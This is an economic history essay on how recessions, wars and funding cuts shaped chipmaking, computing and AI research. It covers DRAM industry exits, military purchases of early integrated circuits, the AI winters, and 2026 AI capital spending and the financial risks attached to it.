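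### Why research held up better than construction

In theory a recession is a good time to do research, because engineers have less to do in half-empty factories and a product that takes two years to develop can reach the market in time for the recovery. But research pays back late and is hard to borrow against, since a lender can't repossess a half-finished manufacturing process. A firm that runs short of cash may therefore have to cut even promising research.

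Scalise said in 2001 that companies tend to cut research in downturns, and argued that the government should therefore fund more of it. However, his association's 2025 *Factbook* describes research spending by American chip firms as consistently high regardless of the sales cycle. The two statements don't have to conflict, since chip firms may well differ from companies in general, but each suited what the association was asking for at the time.

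The *Factbook*'s evidence on 2001 is also limited. It shows research rising as a share of sales in 2001 and 2002, but when sales fall by a third, an unchanged research budget rises by half as a share of sales. The share would have risen even if firms had cut research by a quarter. The association's figures also start in 2001, so they don't show spending before the crash. They support only the more modest conclusion that research held up better than sales. From 2001 to 2024, research spending by American chip firms grew by about 7.5% a year, while their capital spending grew by 5.2% a year and had much sharper falls. In 2024 they spent $70 billion on research and $49.5 billion on capital equipment.

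Competition gives the leading chipmakers a strong reason to keep developing new nodes during a recession. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments told the symposium that the two-year cycle was purely the result of competition, and that two years was about the shortest time the industry needed to develop a new generation. A chipmaker that stopped development for a year would therefore find it very hard to catch up with a rival that hadn't. It would also miss out on orders for the newest fabs, which are the orders that hold up in a slump. Postponing construction of a fab is much safer, because a firm that has the technology can add capacity later.

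Layoffs can cause damage that doesn't appear in research budgets. Lanier Benkard, an economist at Stanford, told the symposium how Lockheed lost skills when the oil shocks of the 1970s cut demand for its airliner. The labour needed for each plane rose from about 220,000 hours to 450,000, and he estimated that the company's experience faded by about 40% a year. Chipmaking is probably less vulnerable because machines do most of the work and engineers can record the machines' settings. But when participants discussed Lockheed, they also identified a weakness of chip fabs, where progress on a new process often depends on a few engineers who are already busy with several other processes.

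### Firms that left

Recessions changed which companies and countries led the industry. The slump that followed the 1973 oil crisis encouraged Japanese chipmakers to turn from consumer electronics to large computers, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2012). They had already begun to develop DRAM in 1972, before the slump. A government-backed joint research programme then helped them improve it, and they quickly won market share in 64-kilobit chips.

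American firms were already leaving the DRAM business before the slump of 1985. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 15 American producers of 4-kilobit memory chips, 12 of 16-kilobit chips and five of 64-kilobit chips. According to another Cato study, independent American chipmakers' share of the US DRAM market fell from 100% in 1975 to 5% in 1986. The recession of 1985–86 therefore sped up a decline that competition had started. World chip output fell by about 13% in 1985 and American output by about 19%, so roughly two thirds of the American fall would have happened even if American firms had kept their share of the market.

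American firms regained half of the world market by 1997, helped by their strength in microprocessors, though many observers had expected the damage to last. In 1989 an MIT commission had judged the American industry "too fragmented" and called for consolidation (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999). Intel was so weak in the 1980s that it needed $250 million from IBM, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), but a decade later it was the largest chipmaker in the world.

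Japan's last DRAM maker, Elpida, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012 and was taken over by its American rival Micron. A weak market may have determined when Elpida failed, but Japanese firms had been in decline since the 1990s. Chuma and Hashimoto (2008) attribute that decline to organisational limits as chip technology and its markets became more complex.

It is harder to say whether the loss of competitors slowed progress. For a long time, new firms replaced those that left, so there was no overall loss. Flamm measured concentration in the DRAM industry by summing the squares of the firms' market shares. The sum stayed near 0.1, the value for ten equal firms, from the 1970s through the 1990s, but had begun to rise by 2001. Three companies now make most of the world's DRAM, and three equal firms would give 0.33.

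Memory prices have also fallen more slowly since then, as one would expect if weaker competition had reduced the pressure to innovate and expand. But memory cells also became harder to shrink during the same years. Higher development costs could explain both the slower progress and the smaller number of firms, in which case recessions would only have determined which firms failed.

### A chip slump during an AI boom

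Total chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, and memory makers cut their spending especially hard. Yet Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold that year, so total chip sales were a misleading measure of the supply of AI compute. The price-performance of AI chips barely changed over the period, so spending on them must also have multiplied.

The recovery was just as uneven. Chip sales rose by 19.7% in 2024 to a record $630.5 billion, and memory provided about 70% of the increase, judging by the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures. Memory sales rose by 79%, and sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, rose by 21%. Sales of microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, fell by 22%.

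Chip downturns also overlapped with outside events. IC Insights (2022) forecast deep cuts in capital spending for 2023 because of both the collapse in the memory market and new American sanctions on Chinese chipmakers. Simply comparing spending before and after the slump would wrongly attribute all of those cuts to it.

The slump also affected AI later. Fabs take years to build, so the memory capacity that firms decided against in early 2023 would have opened between 2025 and 2027, during the current DRAM shortage. Chipmakers would probably have underestimated AI demand in any case, but the 2023 cuts can only have made the shortage worse, and AI data centres now pay higher prices for memory.

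### What recessions changed

The pace of new chip nodes has had two clear changes in the past half-century, in the 1990s and after 2014, and neither coincided with a recession. The slumps of 1974–75, 1985–86, 2001 and 2008–09 did not change the pace, and it had already slowed before the slump of 2022. If recessions caused lasting changes in the pace, at least one of the changes should have coincided with a slump.

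Delays of a few months could easily be missing from this record, because historians date nodes to the year and companies disagree about when a node begins. If two years is close to the minimum for developing a node, as Doering thought, engineers can't make up lost time by finishing the next one sooner. After a six-month slip, every later node would also arrive six months late, which is a small level shift.

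The effects on the quantity of chips are much clearer. Recessions cut sales within months and capital spending within a year, and the fabs that were never built limited supply later. Cheap chips partly made up for this during the slump. In 2001, Scalise complained of "excessive price attrition". The falling prices hurt his members, but anyone who still had money could buy more computing.

This evidence comes from slumps in which capital spending fell for no more than about two years. A chipmaker can protect its research for that long by delaying new buildings and drawing on its savings. It might not be able to do so through a depression of five or six years, which the chip industry has never experienced. AI is also more exposed to a recession than it was in 2023, when AI chips were a small enough part of the market to boom while the rest shrank. A recession that made investors unwilling to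 fund data centres would now hit some of the chipmakers' largest customers.

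## Did wars speed computing up or hold it back?

A recession takes customers away from the computer industry, while a major war brings it a very rich one, the military, which needs machines quickly and cares little about their price. But war also moves researchers to other work, destroys equipment and leads governments to keep useful results secret. The projects of the Second World War give mixed evidence on whether it helped, although Nordhaus dated the start of rapid progress in computing to about 1944, which might suggest that it did.

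### Computers in the Second World War

The US Army paid for ENIAC, usually considered the first fully electronic American digital computer, to calculate firing tables for its artillery. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built it at the University of Pennsylvania for about $750,000. It started work only at the end of 1945, after the war, and its operators had to rewire it for each new problem.

The team's next design, EDVAC, mattered more. It would keep its instructions in memory, and the mathematician John von Neumann began advising on it in 1944. His description of the idea circulated so widely that Army lawyers decided nobody could patent it, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). Anyone was then free to build on the idea, and many people did.

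Britain had an electronic machine running almost two years before ENIAC. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, built Colossus to help break the cipher that the German high command used for its teleprinter messages. The first Colossus began work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in early 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war. The government then dismantled most of them and kept the project secret until the 1970s, so Flowers couldn't tell possible backers that he had already built large, reliable electronic machines. Some of the knowledge survived through people like Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus and later set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University. In 1948, engineers there ran the first program stored in electronic memory.

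In Germany the war mostly held computing back. Konrad Zuse finished the Z3, a working programmable computer made from telephone relays, in Berlin in May 1941. An aviation research institute gave him some money, but the army had called him up in 1939, and after his release he also worked for an aircraft company. His colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed a much faster electronic machine. Officials rejected it because it would take about two years, and they expected to win the war before then. Bombs destroyed the Z3 in 1943. Zuse got its successor, the Z4, out of Berlin in 1945, but it didn't go back into regular use until 1950, in Zurich.

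The war also ended a project in the United States. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry had nearly completed an electronic machine for solving systems of equations when they left for war work in 1942, and neither ever finished it.

### From radar to the transistor

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, began basic research on solids in the 1930s because AT&T wanted something to replace the huge numbers of relays and amplifiers in its network. William Shockley built a solid-state amplifier there in 1939, but it didn't work, as Slomovic (1988) recounts in *Anteing Up*. He then left to do war work on anti-submarine tactics, and his colleague Walter Brattain worked on ways to detect submarines. They returned to the problem in 1945, and in late 1947 Brattain and John Bardeen made the first transistor.

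During the war, other scientists studied the materials that Bell Labs would need for the transistor. Radar receivers used small crystals to detect very short radio waves, so MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory paid for research on semiconductors such as germanium, including work by Karl Lark-Horovitz's group at Purdue University. Without that research, Shockley's team might have gone on failing for some time, so the war did not necessarily delay the transistor by several years.

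Purdue nearly discovered the transistor effect before Bell Labs did. In June 1948 Shockley asked Harold Zahl of the Army Signal Corps, which was funding the Purdue group, whether the group had already found it. Zahl said it hadn't but was probably only six months away. If he was right, the world would have had the transistor by about 1949 even without Bell Labs. It might not have had it by then without the war, though, because wartime radar money had paid for much of Purdue's work.

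### Korea and the Cold War

The Korean War began in June 1950, and American defence spending rose quickly. IBM designed its 701 computer in response and at first called it the Defense Calculator. IBM staff collected promises of orders from government laboratories and aircraft companies before they had a finished machine, and the company eventually built 19.

SAGE, an air-defence network that combined radar reports from across North America, was a much larger programme. IBM supplied more than 50 large computers for it. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT computer that cost the Navy and Air Force $4–5 million. That was about ten times the price of a UNIVAC, one of the first computers sold commercially, and few private customers would have paid that much for an experiment. The magnetic-core memory that engineers developed for Whirlwind later became standard in commercial computers.

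Mowery reports that federal money covered 59% of the computer research at seven large companies, including IBM, between 1949 and 1959. Expected federal purchases also helped persuade IBM to put a commercial computer, the 650, into full development. IBM expected to sell 250 of them, including 50 to the federal government, and eventually sold 1,800. Civilian demand alone would therefore have justified the machine, but IBM didn't know that when it made the decision.

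The military paid for transistor factories as well as research. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding trial production lines at five companies, and in 1956 the Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving production. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private buyers did.

The military helped to spread the transistor. Bell Labs had worried that the military would classify the invention, and showed it to military researchers only about a week before the public announcement. But when Bell Labs held a symposium on transistors in 1951, the armed forces distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense. They later required chip suppliers to arrange a second source, meaning another company that could make an identical part, which forced competitors to share designs and manufacturing knowledge. Governments could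 therefore choose to avoid the kind of secrecy that held back Colossus, even when military tension was high.

### The first chips

*Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report from Air Force Systems Command, gives military policy, especially the Air Force's own management, much of the credit for the invention of the integrated circuit. The Air Force was not a neutral judge, and Slomovic gives the military less credit. Each service had its own programme to shrink electronics. The Army spent $26 million on packing separate components into small modules, the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force pursued what it called molecular electronics. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government money, though his employer had military customers in mind. Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out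 a practical way to manufacture them the following year.

The military made its main contribution afterwards, as a buyer. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, early chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, so they were worth using only where size and power use were critical. In a demonstration for the Air Force in 1961, 587 chips did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, still decided not to use integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

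In 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer of chips.

The table below shows how the American market changed. The shipments and government shares are from Slomovic, and the average prices are from her main source, the economist John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry.

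| Year | Chip shipments | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The shares are approximate, and Mowery, using a different source, gives 55% for 1965. Prices also varied widely around the averages. By November 1965 a simple Fairchild logic chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Even so, government agencies bought nearly all the chips while they were expensive, and private buyers took over as prices fell. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10% of a $2.1 billion market.

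### Did military orders make chips cheaper?

Prices fell while the military was buying, but that alone doesn't show that its orders were the reason. The usual argument that they were relies on the experience curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles:

*c* = *c*₁ × *Z*^(−*b*)

Here *Z* is the number of units ever made, *c*₁ is the cost of the first one, and *b* measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of 0.32 means a fall of 20% per doubling. Tilton estimated a fall of 20–30% for early semiconductors. The figures in the table imply that chipmakers had sold about 80,000 integrated circuits by the end of 1962 and about 240 million by the end of 1968. Cumulative sales therefore doubled between 11 and 12 times, and the average price fell by about 23% per doubling, which is within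 Tilton's range.

A curve like this can appear even if experience does nothing. Suppose advances elsewhere in science cut the cost of a product by 10% a year. Demand would grow by 10% a year at a constant price, and by roughly another 10% because the product gets cheaper. Output then doubles about every three and a half years, while the cost falls by about 30%. Plotting cost against cumulative output would show a 30% experience curve, even though all the improvement came from outside and the lower price caused much of the extra output. Adding a time trend rarely helps, because experience and time rise together when output grows smoothly.

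*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American production in the Second World War to study whether producing more lowers costs. Wartime demand depended mainly on the fighting, not on prices. Price was among the official criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 it had been dropped from the list and speed of delivery came first. Production also rose and then fell, so experience was less closely tied to the passage of time. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

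The study used three datasets. One gave the working hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, month by month. Another gave early and late costs for 523 military products, partly from a once-classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last contained price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For each dataset, Lafond and his co-authors estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much with time alone.

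| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours per unit, 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, War Department branches | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. The result for contract prices is the weakest, because the effect of experience is too uncertain to distinguish from zero once the time trend is included. The measured effect of experience may also reflect research, which tends to grow with production and which they couldn't measure for each product. Most of these products were fixed designs made in large numbers, while chip designs changed constantly.

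Wartime demand wasn't completely independent of productivity either. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied 61 American aircraft plants and found that those that had produced the most by the end of the war were already more productive more than a year earlier. The government had sent orders to plants it expected would deliver, so a simple experience curve would exaggerate how much the plants learned from those orders.

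To avoid this, Ilzetzki estimated the demand on each plant from how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants were making. The military had strategic reasons for how many bombers or fighters it wanted. Britain needed fighters early on, for instance, and American commanders wanted bombers after Pearl Harbor. When demand rose by 1% for such reasons, a plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60–100% larger in plants that were already using their capacity heavily. Those plants adopted production lines, subcontracted more work and did more to prevent absenteeism, presumably because they had no easier way to meet their orders.

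This is probably the best evidence that urgent orders can improve technology as well as increase output. The Minuteman programme put similar pressure on semiconductor companies, because no single supplier could deliver parts as fast as the Air Force needed them.

However, gains in war plants did not make American industry as a whole more efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* found that manufacturing output per combined unit of labour and capital fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944. In 1948 it was still about 9% below its 1941 level. Factories that had learned to build bombers couldn't use most of that skill after the war. But the methods chipmakers used for missile circuits also worked for civilian ones.

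### Computing without the wars

The chip figures allow a rough estimate of how computing would have developed without these wars. Suppose the government had bought no chips and private customers had bought as many as they did. The industry would have sold about three million chips by the end of 1965, roughly as many as it had sold to all customers by the end of 1964. If costs fell as cumulative sales rose, as the experience curve assumes, chips would have become cheaper about a year later than they did. If half of the fall in cost came with time instead of experience, the delay would have been shorter.

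The assumption about private customers is weak. They bought those three million chips at prices that military orders had helped to bring down, and in 1962, when a chip cost $50, they bought almost none. So the delay would probably have been longer than a year. How much longer depends on how soon a private buyer would have paid the high early prices, and IBM's decision on the System/360 suggests that this could have taken a while.

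Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?* describes a 2006 book in which the economist Vernon Ruttan argued that large, long-term government investment drove almost every general-purpose technology of the past century, including information technology. For computing, the argument works better for production than for invention. Zuse and Atanasoff started in the 1930s without military orders, and AT&T wanted a transistor for its telephones. Several groups were close to the same ideas, so the loss of any one of them would probably have caused only a short delay. But turning these ideas into an industry took a great deal of money, most of which came from the armed forces at first.

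Europe offers a partial comparison. The British radar engineer G. W. A. Dummer described the idea of the integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. Britain then cut back its missile and space programmes in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while the United States expanded its own. European defence ministries also gave most of their contracts to established suppliers, whereas the Pentagon was willing to buy from newcomers such as Texas Instruments. American firms took the lead. This suggests that military orders strongly influenced where the chip industry grew. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress worldwide, because the United States also had a much larger civilian market, and European firms could buy or license American technology.

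The wars more likely brought computing forward by some years than created an industry that would not otherwise have existed. Civilian demand for computers and chips was enormous, and it kept growing after the military's share had become small. The gain was therefore a level shift, meaning a one-time advance rather than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Its size is very uncertain, particularly for the 1940s, when the same war paid for some machines and ended work on others.

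Military orders sped up chipmaking because the armed forces were the main customer. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, planning to spend about $200 million over six years. It took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed to meet its objectives, partly because commercial buyers dominated the market by then. A future war would probably do little to speed up chipmaking through extra orders, but a war over Taiwan could close many of the world's most advanced fabs.

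## What happened to AI when its funding was cut?

Chipmakers soon found civilian customers to replace the military, but AI researchers did not. The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, provided most American funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Because AI relied on one main backer, it could lose its funding even without a recession. The field went through two periods of reduced funding and low expectations, known as AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and another beginning in the late 1980s.

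### The Vietnam War and the Mansfield Amendment

In the 1960s ARPA let AI researchers do largely as they liked. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and set few specific goals for that work.

In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the annual defence bill. During the Vietnam War, many Americans disliked how much university science the military paid for. The amendment limited the Pentagon's basic research to work with a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. It is the clearest case of an outside shock in the history of AI funding, because its cause had nothing to do with AI.

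The cuts changed the kind of AI research more than the amount. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for the three leading centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not fall much. But officials wanted more interim reports and quicker results, and the Pentagon transferred several basic computer science programmes to the civilian National Science Foundation. Some of the pressure came from inside ARPA. Lawrence Roberts, who took over its computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for Congress to ask what the money was for.

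The best-documented loss was in speech recognition. In 1971 Roberts started a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand 1,000 spoken words. A second five years was to follow. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest and may have exceeded the goal, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems. Some ARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second half. J.C.R. Licklider, who had once run the same office, thought the project had met its main objectives but had no impressive device to show for it. Disappointment with AI played a part in the cancellation, but ARPA might have been more patient before 1969.

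DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, but IBM and other companies kept working on it. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975. Their program at IBM needed about an hour of computer time to decode one sentence, which was hundreds of times too slow for ordinary use. They later founded Dragon Systems, which began selling software for natural dictation in 1997, once desktop computers were fast enough. More government money in the late 1970s would probably have improved the methods, but it could not have brought such a product to market eight years sooner.

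### The Lighthill report

The British cuts had more to do with AI itself. The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. The Council wanted help in deciding on grant requests, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* by John McCarthy, a founder of AI who did not think highly of Lighthill's report. Lighthill worked mainly on fluid dynamics and was new to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he described his report as a layman's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

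Lighthill's report appeared in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought that work on general-purpose robots, which was meant to link the two, had achieved very little. He also argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows too quickly. This was a serious objection, because the programs of the time did have that weakness.

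The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?*, finds that the verdict also had other causes. Throughout his career Lighthill believed that the best research stays close to practical problems, and the Council had steered his supposedly independent report at the start. Lighthill submitted the report in 1972, before the oil crisis began in October 1973, so the crisis can't explain his criticism. A weak economy may have made it easier to cut grants afterwards.

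AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, and robotics suffered most. Some researchers left the country, including Geoffrey Hinton, who finished a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to California after having trouble finding support in Britain. His work continued there, so the funding cut harmed Britain more than it harmed the field. Large-scale British funding returned in 1983, after Japan had announced its own ambitious programme.

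Accounts differ on how much the report affected the United States. The National Research Council says it led the Pentagon to review DARPA's AI programme, after which DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, a California institute that had built a well-known mobile robot called Shakey. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country". The Mansfield Amendment was already pushing DARPA towards military work, so the cuts to robotics might well have happened anyway.

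### Strategic Computing and the Lisp machines

DARPA came back to AI in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. The program aimed to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money was for industry.

The table shows federal spending on AI research in millions of dollars, from figures that the National Research Council reproduces. The Strategic Computing column is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

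| Year | All federal AI research | Strategic Computing's part | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 49 | 22 |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 | 34 |
| 1986 | 252 | 116 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 | 36 |

These figures show no collapse. Strategic Computing's share fell by about a fifth in 1987 and recovered the next year. DARPA cut basic AI research by $8 million in 1988, but civilian agencies added $8.5 million. The total in 1988 was 2.6 times the 1984 total, so the government would have had to cut it by more than 60% to return it to its level at the start of the boom.

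The heavier cuts came at the end of the decade. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI would soon deliver much and moved money elsewhere. He had reason to doubt it, because contractors were struggling to meet the programme's published milestones. Budget pressure probably contributed too. A 1985 law required automatic cuts across the federal budget if the deficit exceeded set limits, and defence spending fell after the Cold War. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research among other work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

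Commercial AI also declined sharply at about the same time. Several companies made Lisp machines, expensive computers that ran Lisp, the main programming language of AI, much faster than ordinary ones. Many of their customers wanted expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge using a long list of rules. By the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The cause lay within computing, though it may have looked like an outside shock to the owners of Lisp machine companies. Cheaper machines were good for AI research. Expert systems also often broke down when the facts or working practices behind their rules changed, which made companies more reluctant to buy them.

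Much of the work continued under other names. By the 1990s, companies were using more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems, and many more were built into ordinary software. Researchers who had worked on NASA projects as students went to Microsoft, where they built the program behind the assistant in Office 97. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser patent rules account for part of the increase.

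The Mansfield Amendment was the only one of the three episodes that clearly began outside the field, and it cut budgets the least. The deeper cuts came when officials had lost faith in AI, and outside pressure made it harder to ask them for patience. Even then, funding fell much further for some kinds of AI than for others. It is hard to say how much the winters slowed progress, because the methods that eventually worked best needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1975 or 1990.

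### Cheap research in two recessions

The recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 had no obvious effect on AI. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were then an unfashionable academic subject, and the people working on them needed little more than salaries and a few computers. A Canadian research institute began supporting a small group around Hinton in 2004. The United States even increased public research funding during the second recession, giving the National Science Foundation an extra $3 billion in its 2009 stimulus law.

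AlexNet, the network that convinced many researchers that the approach worked, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Hinton and two of his students had trained it for about six days on two video-game graphics cards that cost roughly $500 each. A stock market slump could hardly have stopped research on such a small scale.

### The money behind AI now

AI can no longer progress on budgets like that. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Most of this is for AI, though some is for warehouses and ordinary computing. After adjusting for inflation, the four companies spend as much in a day as the American government spent on AI research in all of 1988.

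Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives most of the following figures. The figures for Meta's cash flow come from *美科技巨头集体举债* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial site 金融界 about borrowing by American technology companies. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates, minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
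|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion | negative |
| Google | $51 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Over the 12 months to September, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Google's figure for the quarter also includes a European fine and a build-up of chips for sale. Fitzgerald expects the group to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, some $270 billion more than in 2026. That increase is more than four times the cash they had left over, so they will need much higher profits or a lot of borrowing.

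The companies that develop AI models depend on this spending because they rent much of their computing power from the cloud companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its finances in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 for a planned stock-market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million.

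Anthropic blamed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for a donation scheme (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). It has therefore signed many long contracts, and its commitments came to $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes $150–175 billion of likely payments outside that total.

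If Anthropic paid the $895 billion in equal parts over 20 years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, compared with revenue now running at $68 billion a year. The payments won't be equal, and the company has other costs. Its customers have committed to much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Long-term customer contracts were worth only about $10.8 billion in June.

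### How a financial shock would reach AI

When share prices fall, raising money by selling shares becomes more expensive. If an AI company worth $1 trillion raises $50 billion by selling new shares, the new investors get about 5% of the company. If its value has fallen to $250 billion, they get about 17% for the same money, and the existing owners may prefer to build less. Some sales may not happen at all. When Anthropic first announced its planned listing, it said the sale would depend on market conditions.

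Debt is a newer weakness. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A wider count of AI debt had already reached about $450 billion by October 1, according to Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026). If a war or a government debt crisis raised interest rates, weaker borrowers such as specialist data-centre companies would have to stop building first. The largest companies have more time, partly because their loans last so long. Meta has sold bonds that fall due in 2065, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has sold a 100-year bond, according to Rijo's *AI's debt bill* (2026).

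An ordinary recession would also reduce revenue. Businesses would try to spend less on AI, and advertisers, who provide most of Google's and Meta's income, usually cut their budgets early in a downturn. AI companies are already lowering prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Long-term contracts could pass financial trouble from one company to the next. Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. If a large customer failed to pay, Google would still owe its suppliers. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become complex, circular and opaque, which made trouble more likely to spread, as 信報財經新聞's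 *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* reported. The Bank also pointed to rising borrowing costs and conflict in the Middle East. Share prices had already fallen sharply on doubts about AI companies, but were still high by some measures.

### Would AI slow sharply?

The argument for a sharp slowdown is that AI depends on growth in spending, not just on its level. The largest buyers can barely cover the bill with their own cash. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding growth, orders for chips and data centres would fall within months. AI developers have also signed contracts that they need to grow to fulfil. In its October filing, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." A company that failed to do so might have to give up computing power just as investors became unwilling to help.

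Research would be an obvious place for an AI company short of cash to save money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, but $2.4 billion on serving customers. A company could postpone its next large training run without losing any revenue that year.

But cancelling research saves money only if the company can also stop paying for the computers. Under many of its contracts, Anthropic owes the money whether it uses the capacity or not. If customers left, it would make sense to train new models on the idle machines. A fall in demand might therefore leave more computing power for research, as long as the company could still pay its bills.

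Anthropic could probably cover its expenses for some time if its revenue fell. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If its revenue halved and its expenses stayed at $17.5 billion a quarter, it would lose about $9 billion a quarter, and the money would last four years. The money would run out sooner if expenses rose as new contracts began. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities, and smaller developers have much less.

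Data centres would also outlast their owners' financial problems. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40. If an owner went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell or rent out the machines, and stronger companies could get them cheaply. Computing power is also scarce at present, so a mild fall in demand would at first mean lower rents and shorter waits. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

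Funding cuts slow the growth of AI computing power much more than they reduce the computing power that already exists. On Epoch AI's figures, if spending on AI chips had stayed flat for a year after the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI computing power would still have doubled, because the same money would have bought better chips. The stock would otherwise have tripled again, so the delay would have been about five months. If spending had halved, the stock would have grown by about half, a delay of about eight months.

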